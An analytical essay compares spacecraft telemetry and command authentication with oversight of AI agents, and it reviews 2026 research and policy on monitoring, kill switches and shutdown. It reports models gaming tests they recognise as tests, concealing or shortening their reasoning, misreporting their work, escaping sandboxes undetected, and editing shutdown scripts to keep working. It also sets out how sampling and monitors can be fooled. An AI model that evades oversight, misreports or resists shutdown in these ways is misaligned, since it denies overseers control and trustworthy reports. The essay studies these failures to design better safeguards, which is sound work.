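Beacon tones carry much less information. On Deep Space 1, the probe that also tested Remote Agent, onboard software assessed the spacecraft's health and picked one of four radio tones to signal how urgently it needed contact, according to JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*. Each tone carries two bits. Small antennas and cheap receivers can pick up the tones, which frees the large dishes for other missions. The *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report* lists the beacon among twelve technologies that the mission validated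 in flight.

New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, was the first mission to use such tones in regular operation, SpaceNews reported. While it hibernates with much of its equipment off, it sends a tone once a week, either green or one of several shades of red. In about 250 weeks of hibernation between 2007 and 2014, NASA received only a handful of red tones. Operators can't learn from green tones about faults the software missed, but they planned to wake the probe for about two months of each year and check its systems, so they would probably have found a serious one.

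The tone gives operators the onboard software's judgement but none of the evidence behind it. This is fine for a hibernating spacecraft, where few things can go wrong. It's much less reassuring for an agent that makes decisions all week, because the software would have to recognise a bad decision before it could send a red tone. If the tone is weekly, operators may also notice a fault up to seven days later. They should treat a missing tone as an alarm too, because a failed transmitter can't send a red one.

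Event summaries give operators some of the information they miss between contacts. Deep Space 1's software was meant to follow an alarm with a summary of what had happened since the last contact. But a summary leaves out whatever the software ranks as unimportant, which may well include the first signs of an unforeseen fault. A faster downlink would let operators read more of the full log, though it would not necessarily make an agent consult them more often.

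Independent sensors let operators check a suspect part without relying on what that part reports. TIMED's designers could have its software multiply a flight computer's current by the supply voltage and switch to the spare if the result exceeded 14 watts. But a computer that draws 13 watts while working on the wrong problem passes this test, and most sensors have the same weakness.

Operators can also run a model of the system on the ground and compare its behavior with what the system reports. Voyager 2's engineers did something similar when they predicted how its damaged receiver would drift with temperature. For a learned agent, the obvious model is an identical copy. The comparison would expose corrupted memory on the distant machine, but if the original learned the wrong goal, the copy would make the same bad choices. The copy also needs the same inputs, which may be too large to send.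 Without them, small differences in input can lead the two agents to different decisions even when neither is faulty.

Finally, people can watch a system's effects from outside. Navigators measure a spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, so an engine burn would show up even if the telemetry left it out. For a model running on someone else's servers, the equivalents might be electricity use, network traffic or complaints from people it has affected. This evidence is hard to fake, but it rarely shows why something happened, and it arrives only after the system has had an effect.

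### Inspecting a sample of actions

When operators can't read everything, they can inspect a random sample. Suppose that they check each action with a probability of 2% and that 50 of the system's actions are faulty. The chance that they see at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

That is surprisingly good for so little work. Operators would have to inspect about 5.8% of actions to raise it to 95%. But the calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a faulty action when they see it and that the system does not influence what they see. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

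| Assumption | Chance of seeing at least one faulty action |
|---|---|
| Inspectors recognise every faulty action | 64% |
| Concealment makes them miss half, independently each time | 39% |
| There is an even chance that they can't recognise this kind of fault at all | 32% |
| The system foresees four in five inspections and behaves well in those | 18% |
| Operators inspect 2% of hours instead of 2% of actions, and all 50 faults fall within one hour | 2% |
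| The system picks its own 2% and leaves the faults out | 0% |

In the second and third rows, inspectors miss half of the faulty actions on average. The third is worse because a shared blind spot hides all 50 at once, so inspecting more of them doesn't help. The fifth row matters in practice because downloading logs in blocks is convenient. Clustering doesn't make a sample of individual actions less likely to catch a fault, but it can make a sample of whole hours much less likely to.

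Delay adds to the damage even when inspection catches the fault. If operators inspect a random 2% of actions, the first faulty action they see is on average the fiftieth. Suppose the system commits ten faulty actions a day, the sample takes three days to reach an inspector, and a stop order takes another day to get back. The system then commits about 40 more, for an average total of 90. If a single action can do irreversible harm, operators have only a 2% chance of inspecting it, and they see it only after it has happened. Random inspection is therefore a good way to find small, recurring faults, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe.

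The problem in the last row has a partial remedy. The system first sends a short digital fingerprint of its whole log, which operators can use to check individual entries. Operators then request entries chosen with random numbers generated on Earth. If the system rewrites an entry after sending the fingerprint, the two will no longer match, and a refusal to send an entry is a warning sign. The entries could still have been false from the start, so a separate recorder should write them. The exchange also adds a round trip, which takes a trivial amount of time in Earth orbit but two days at Voyager 1.

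### Models that suspect a test

The situation in the fourth row of the table now occurs with AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, concludes that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

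Chinese models show the same trend. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

The 96% figure is less informative than it looks, because a model that raises the possibility of a test in every situation, real or not, can't use that suspicion to tell tests from real situations. Operators need to know whether the model behaves differently when it thinks somebody is checking, and there is little evidence on this.

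Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and found that, in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested shaped some concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little idea of how large the effect was, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse.

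*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with an incentive to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment was a few days' work on a single artificial environment, and its author calls it very tentative. If the pattern is general, though, anyone who judged Fable 5.2 by tests it recognised as tests would underestimate its cheating rate almost fivefold.

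Distance probably makes this worse. A model in a laboratory has to guess from small clues whether a situation is real, while an agent on a probe that has just passed behind the Sun can work out from the orbit alone that nobody will see what it does for weeks. Random checks of a complete log help because the agent can't know which entries operators will later ask for.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

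Current AI models often work through a problem in writing before they act. This text, the *chain of thought*, seems well suited to telemetry because it can reveal a bad plan before the model carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, argued that developers should monitor it for signs of intent to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and might not remain available.

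Reading a model's written reasoning should work for hard tasks, because if a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps have to be in the text. But the amount models can do without writing has increased quickly. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best figure for earlier models in AISI's tests was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models do it unprompted.

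Developers see the same decline. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease". OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Even when operators receive a model's written reasoning, it can mislead them. In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, so a monitor that accepted this justification would have let the attack through. The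 model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less pronounced results.

A monitor that reads only a model's actions can miss escapes too. AISI had models try to leave a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI was testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the model refused to try in 64% of its runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

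In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

A slow link also limits how much text a remote system can send for monitoring. Sending thirty thousand words of uncompressed English, about 180 kilobytes, would take two and a half hours at Voyager 1's 160 bits per second. The monitor would therefore have to run on board and send only its verdict, so operators would again receive something like a beacon tone.

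### Self-reports and evidence the agent does not control

Some designers would rather make the agent truthful than add many monitors. Nayebi ranks truthfulness above the agent's ordinary task, and Soares and colleagues require that the agent not deceive its programmers. This approach is attractive on a slow link because the agent has seen what happened, and operators may learn more from one honest sentence about what went wrong than from a day of raw sensor data.

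An honest agent can still be mistaken. A system with Carey's sign error would sincerely report that it was serving people well. A dishonest agent that is hiding a great deal may also send the same message as an honest agent with nothing to report.

Current models do not yet meet that standard. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cyber tests in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive, and some may have misunderstood the rules. An inaccurate report is equally unhelpful to an operator deciding whether to send a stop order, whether the model lied or sincerely misunderstood.

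Fable 5.2's accounts of its own work, for example, were so convincing that peralice first suspected the automatic graders of raising false alarms. Only the code revealed that the numbers in those accounts differed slightly from the ones the model had used.

A small calculation shows how little comfort a good report provides. Suppose that one system in a hundred has a serious fault, that sound systems always report that all is well, and that nine in ten faulty ones do too, because they are mistaken or hiding something. After a good report, the chance of a fault is

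$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99} \approx 0.9\%$$

Suppose the chance that a system is faulty is 1%. If the same faulty systems give a good report every time, a hundred more good reports leave that chance unchanged. A crude sensor that the system can't influence would lower it, even if the sensor misses half of all faults. One clean reading lowers the chance to 0.5%, and four lower it to about 0.06% if the misses are independent.

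In this example, a sound system never reports a fault, so a single fault report shows that the system is unsound. Real systems raise some false alarms, but a report of a fault is still stronger evidence than a report that all is well. Operators should therefore encourage the agent to report trouble and should act on those reports, but they should look elsewhere for reassurance. The agent can nominate the log entries it considers most important for operators to see, while random numbers from Earth determine which other entries they review.

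Rein (2026), who works at the evaluation organisation METR, argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat everything a possibly adversarial model produces, including its reasoning, as untrusted input, and protect the tools that record it as they would any critical security system. Rein also notes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning, although agents at OpenAI have already tried to weaken its monitoring. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run ended only about two and a half hours after that, even though the company could reach the computers instantly.

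On a spacecraft, a protected recorder fits most naturally in the simple layer beneath the agent, which can keep a log that the agent can't edit and send it over the same link as the agent's reports. When a model runs on someone else's servers, its developer sees only the logs that the servers' owner chooses to share.

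## Who can change a deployed system, and who must be kept from doing so

A system has to determine whether an instruction came from its operators. A perfectly corrigible agent accepts a new objective from its operators and helps them install it. If it can't distinguish them from an intruder, it will do the same for the intruder. The more readily a system cooperates with correction, the more an attacker gains by taking over the correction channel. In the earlier comparison of fixed and revisable objectives, such takeovers account for a large part of $h$, the chance that a system accepts a harmful update.

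### How a system recognises its operator

Spacecraft and drones usually rely on a cryptographic key, a long secret number. Engineers store one copy on board and keep another on the ground. A command then goes through three steps:

1. The ground computer combines the command with the key to calculate a short *authentication code*, and transmits the command and the code together.
2. The spacecraft repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the codes differ, it discards the command.
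3. Each command also carries a number higher than the last one. The spacecraft rejects any number that it has already passed.

The commands are numbered to guard against replay, because a recorded command still carries a valid code. An order to fire a thruster for ten seconds may be right on Monday but disastrous if someone resends it on Thursday.

If all the drones in a fleet share a key, an enemy who captures one may extract the key and use it to command the rest. *Digital signatures* avoid this. The operators sign commands with a private key they keep to themselves, and each drone carries only the public key that checks the signatures, so a captured drone contains nothing that can command the others.

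NASA's standard for protecting space systems requires missions to encrypt the command link, and any backup link must at least authenticate commands. MAVLink, a protocol common on small drones, makes signing optional. Signing adds 13 bytes to each message, including a timestamp that serves the same purpose as the command number and a 48-bit code that a random guess would match about once in 280 trillion tries.

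Older satellites relied more on the difficulty of finding the right frequency, command format and antenna, which was weak protection. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in 2011 that somebody had interfered with NASA's Terra satellite twice in 2008 and completed every step needed to command it, but sent no commands.

A valid authentication code shows only that the sender had the key. Genuine controllers sent the faulty commands that turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth and ended Viking 1's mission. A thief, or a controller acting under threat, could also send a command with a valid code. Guarding against coercion takes something beyond cryptography, such as approval from a second person in another place.

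### Strict checks and loose ones

An operator who loses the authentication key is locked out of a spacecraft just as an intruder would be, and nobody can go there to install a new one. Stronger authentication makes the lockout more complete. A restart can also lock out an operator who still has the key. If it erases the onboard computer's record of the last command number, the computer may reject new commands or accept old ones again.

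Designers can keep a spare key and a copy of the count in permanent memory, though an attacker could steal the spare key too. They could also have the spacecraft drop its checks after a long silence, since a lost key may have caused it. But then anyone able to jam the link could cause the silence and take over.

Loose checks on who can send commands sometimes save a mission. In 2014 a group of volunteers, with NASA's permission, regained control of ISEE-3, a probe launched in 1978 that the agency had stopped using. They fired its thrusters before the propulsion system failed. They needed old documents and a very large antenna but no secret key, so a stranger with the same resources could have done this without NASA's permission.

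Requiring approval from several parties can reduce both risks at once. Suppose that $n$ people each hold a key and that a command needs any $k$ of them. If an attacker obtains each key with probability $s$, and each key is lost or its holder unreachable with probability $\ell$, then

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}s^i(1-s)^{n-i}$$

$$P(\text{lockout}) = \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\ell^{\,i}(1-\ell)^{n-i}$$

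With $s$ at 1% and $\ell$ at 5%, the results are:

| Keys needed | Chance of takeover | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Requiring any three of five keys makes takeover about a thousand times less likely than relying on a single key, and lockout more than forty times less likely. Requiring all three of three keys makes takeover even less likely but locks the operators out one time in seven.

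The weak point is again the formula's assumption that failures are independent. Five keys in the same building can burn together, and five holders with the same employer may all follow the same improper order. The people who maintain the master key of the internet's domain name system keep it at two sites. Each site has seven designated officers, and at least three of them must take part before anyone can use the key there. In February 2020 the maintainers still had to postpone a signing ceremony by several days because they could not open a safe.

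Collecting signatures also takes time, which adds to $t_{\text{decide}}$. Designers can set the number of signatures required according to what the command does. One key might be enough to halt a rover on level ground, while giving it a new objective might require three of five keys. An attacker with one stolen key could then stop the rover but not redirect it. For a drone in flight, a forged stop can be as bad as a forged redirection, so the two commands probably need equal protection.

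### A maker's influence as a security risk

Cryptography can establish who sent an instruction but not who should have the right to send it. When one organisation trains a model and another runs it, both may claim that right. The question reached the US courts in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

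The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a *supply-chain risk* under two statutes. This label lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the two designations went to different courts.

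*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) details what each side said about access to Claude after deployment.

| | Department of War | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Live access | On 17 March, it called it reasonably likely that the company would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, it wrote only about model updates | It cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems |
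| Monitoring | It feared hidden backdoors in a "black box" | It cannot see the department's prompts, or the risk scores that the government version records |
| Updates | A new version might arrive "poisoned" | A new version is a whole new model, which the department and cloud providers test before use |
| Usage limits | They amount to an operational veto | They are contract terms that it has no technical means to enforce |

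The department based its claim about a veto partly on a meeting in December 2025. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, an urgent operation would have depended on reaching someone at Anthropic, although Claude would have kept running whether or not anyone answered.

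Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that the company did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and had written that live access was not its "true concern". Lin answered the remaining worry, that Anthropic could slip unwanted functions into an update, by pointing out that many defence suppliers could do the same.

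The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, which is broader than the wording in the California case. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, which had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

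The rulings disagree less about the facts of access than their outcomes suggest. A maker can have no access to a model after delivery and still have decided, months earlier, what it will refuse. A refusal during an operation has the same effect on a commander whether someone ordered it that morning or trained it into the model last year. But the department can look for a trained refusal before it relies on the model, whereas no test in advance can rule out a live shut-off.

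The evidence seems to favour Anthropic on live access and to be mixed on the other points. The California record gives a partly innocent explanation for one refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which rejected some of its prompts, and the company worked with the agency to fix this. The fear of a poisoned update is more reasonable in general than Lin's answer implies, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing might miss a hidden behaviour. But that fear applies to every supplier of large models, and the department decides when to install a new version.

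Lawyers and commentators have mostly argued about what a buyer may demand. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the hearing in May that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

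Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

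Anthropic's victory in California does not lift the designation that the appeals court upheld. The government had already told that court that the designation and the action challenged in California were "distinct agency actions", as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported on 3 September.

### Models that nobody can recall

Claude's maker has no link to it on a military network, just as the maker of a model with published weights has no link to the copies other people run. But the military network has a known owner who can switch Claude off, while nobody has a list of the machines that run a published model.

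A model's weights are a file that people can copy like any other. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a public forum, where anyone could download them and pass them on. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already saved.

A corrected version reaches only those who install it, which can be slow even with ordinary software. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the fix or were running versions that Microsoft no longer routinely supported. Windows at least has an automatic update service, which downloaded model weights lack. Some users will also prefer to keep the faulty version, such as criminals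 who want an ability that the correction removes.

Whoever runs an open-weight model can correct it very easily, but it is almost impossible for anyone else to do so. This limit also protects users against takeover. An intruder who steals the maker's keys can tamper with future releases, but neither the intruder nor a government that pressures the maker can alter the copies already running.

What remains is indirect control over the things a model needs in order to run or to do harm.

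| Lever | What it can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A cloud company can shut down the servers that run a copy | The copy can run on private machines or with a host in another country |
| Credentials | Services can cancel the passwords and access keys that an agent uses | They must know which ones it holds, and it may have stolen others |
| Payments | Banks and card companies can cut off an account that rents computers | The money may belong to a person who looks legitimate, or move as cryptocurrency |
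| Chips | Hardware can stop working when its licence expires | Chips without the mechanism keep running |
| Voluntary updates | Makers can offer a version that is both safer and better | Those who want the old behaviour keep the old version |

Blocking credentials is probably the quickest of these methods. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The vendor says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for services that check each credential with MuleSoft, but the product would not control an account the agent had opened elsewhere.

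Licensed chips would reach further, but only if many countries cooperated. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed such chips in 2024, wants the countries with access to cutting-edge chips to coordinate so that all of them have the licensing mechanism.

A control that reaches only some copies of a system is less useful if the remaining copies can spread. If a faulty assistant runs on 1,000 machines and a host can shut down 950, most of the harm stops. But if the system is an agent that can copy itself, and the 50 remaining copies double in number every day, there will be 1,000 again in a little over four days. The shutdown then gives the operators about four days, which helps only if they use that time to act.

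### The kill-switch debate

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, writes that the model was looking for the test's answer key and executed tens of thousands of actions. On 23 July Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). According to DW, they want the Department of Homeland Security to have the authority to order a company to shut down a model or tool when control is lost.

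Members of Britain's House of Lords made a similar demand in early September and called the switch a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). According to hronika.info's *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones argued that regulators had no flexible way to disconnect a system that had got out of control, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed the idea of a switch in the Commons.

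The British government rejected the proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and signalled that it opposed a new "last-resort power" for the state (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people could still use it, or build its equivalent, elsewhere (BBC report carried by Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

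Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he understood the British parliament's decision to reject an off switch for AI. In his view, a single country's switch would not work without the participation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure (Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026)).

This objection is convincing if the danger is an attack launched from abroad, because British regulators cannot unplug a server in Texas. It is much less convincing if the danger is a faulty system that British banks or hospitals use themselves, since cutting their access would stop the harm in Britain, though they would then have to manage without the system. A headline in IT Pro makes the related point that a switch "only solves half the problem" while British firms rely on foreign technology (Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the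 problem’ with national security*). The government's objection is also weaker in the United States, where an order could go straight to the companies that run many of the leading models.

Strong AI systems run across many servers, so there is no single button to shut one down. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. OpenAI now has an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company says this arrangement would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

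Such a switch is triggered by a monitor, so making it faster helps only with attacks the monitor detects. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

Regular drills would expose some of the other weaknesses. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and penalizing companies that do not comply. Such a drill would show which companies cannot stop their systems and which essential services fail without them. It would reveal little about an agent that hides copies of itself, because it would cover only the copies companies know about.

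### How much control to keep at the centre

The case for keeping control in one place is that faults turn up after release. If a model proves dangerous, a maker that still runs it can withdraw it from every customer within minutes, and a regulator knows whom to contact. One commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* argues that AI is best regulated inside the companies that develop it, because policing every user would require monitoring how everyone uses AI.

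Opponents worry about who would control a central switch, which is an attractive target. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warned that hackers might attack licensed chips and that reactionary regimes might use them to shut projects down. Whoever controls the switch could also make a mistake. After a false alarm, power companies and ambulance services could all lose a model they had come to depend on at the same moment, though the title of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) overstates the danger.

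Moving the switch from companies to government would still leave it open to misuse. The Anthropic dispute gives reason to fear both that a company may use its position to decide what an elected government can do and that a government may punish a company that refuses. Allwork.Space suggests limits on an emergency power: measurable thresholds, documented evidence, rapid court review, and a clear distinction between temporary containment and permanent restrictions.

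Much of this conflict eases if different people hold the power to stop a system and the power to change it. A stop order could take effect at once and lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a court renewed it, which would limit the damage from a wrongful order. A change to the model's behaviour could need signatures from several parties, and customers could test the new version before installing it. These safeguards would delay corrections, and a customer who waits a month to install one runs the faulty model for another month. Requiring several signatures also gives no protection if every signer answers to the same minister or chief executive.

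## How current AI models respond to shutdown and correction

A stop order with every required signature still fails if the model keeps working. A spacecraft's computer executes a valid command because its software gives it no alternative, while a language model receives the order as text alongside its other instructions and has to work out which takes priority. Whether the model stops can depend on how the operators phrased the order and on what the model is doing when the order arrives. Distant operators can't time the order to reach the model at a suitable point in its work.

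### A shutdown script in the middle of a maths test

In 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive experiment on how models respond to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve on a computer they controlled by typing commands. One command fetched the next problem. Partway through, the models received a message that the next use of this command would run a script that shut the machine down. A model could comply by using the command anyway, which meant leaving its task unfinished. It could also interfere with the script, for instance by editing it, and continue with the problems, which the researchers counted as resistance.

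The three most capable models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025. Without instructions on how to treat a shutdown, they resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because they had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The researchers then added an instruction to the user's opening message, telling the model to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if that interfered with its task, the rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when they told the model that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

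Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, than when a similar instruction was in the user's message. OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller model from 2025, resisted in 23.4% of runs when the system prompt asked it to allow shutdown. A participant in a course run by BlueDot, an AI-safety training organisation, repeated this test 100 times in a one-week project and got about 15%, with a margin of error from 8% to 22%. This is a problem for operators of remote agents, because the system prompt is the natural place for rules they want in force before they lose contact.

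### Unclear instructions or self-preservation

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the test and ran several versions of it 1,000 times each on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time.

| What the model knew about shutdown | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Only the warning, which came in the middle of the task | 7% |
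| The opening message said that a shutdown might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| The opening message also put this above all other instructions and explained how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown would also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| No opening message about shutdown, and the order came after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7% compliance rate makes the model's behavior look worse than it was, because the team counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to fetch the next problem. Most of the other runs were not sabotage, and the model often tried to save its results or hand them in early. Many operators would want a probe to save its data before shutting down, if the fault left enough time. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

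The model's written reasoning supports the view that it was trying to finish its task. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete the task, or at least keep its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Sometimes it stopped typing commands because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown, so the clearest version also explained the procedure.

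The versions that worked on Gemini also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The BlueDot project also found no attempts in 100 runs on o4-mini. Google DeepMind concludes that the original test is poor evidence of a survival drive. Its researchers would expect such a drive to show most strongly when a model faces being wiped, yet compliance stayed at 100%. They acknowledge that models could have a mild preference for survival and that resistance might return in a modified test. They see the danger as a model causing harm that neither it nor its user intended.

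A member of the Palisade team has replied that the two groups largely agree. Palisade never attributed the resistance to a general will to survive, and also thinks that a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. The team member disputes how much the clearer wording shows, because Palisade found that an instruction giving shutdown precedence over everything else did not stop every model from resisting. The reply also argues that, with so many possible prompts to try, researchers will nearly always find one that removes a given behaviour. They can also find one that produces it, so it matters how hard they looked. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

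A reader of the DeepMind post made a related objection based on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals lead agents to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The reader argued that a model that blocks its shutdown to finish some sums is already reasoning as theorists feared, and that an explicit instruction to allow shutdown outweighs that reasoning without removing it. Developers could add this instruction, the reader said, but would not anticipate every other harmful shortcut. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a model's reasoning about one assigned task is different from a trained tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. He considers such a tendency plausible but no longer counts this experiment as evidence for it.

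The agent that Soares and colleagues described needs no survival drive to resist correction, because its goal of finishing the task is reason enough. But an agent that ranked outcomes only by its task would not give way because of one sentence in a prompt, and these models did. This suggests that they weigh instructions against one another and that a clear enough instruction can override the others.

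The effective instruction came before the work began, which is encouraging for remote operators because they can send that sort of rule before launch, when there is no communication delay. They also have to get the rule right then. If a model mistakes a stop order for a drill or a forgery, an operator in the same building can correct it in a minute, but a distant operator may not be able to do so in time.

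### How far the tests bear on dangerous cases

A perfect score in 1,000 runs also doesn't show that a model will never fail. A model that failed 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a failure. For the BlueDot project's 100 runs, the corresponding failure rate is about 3%. Ignoring 0.3% of stop orders would be a nuisance in an office assistant, but if a million agents in orbit each received one stop order, about 3,000 would keep running.

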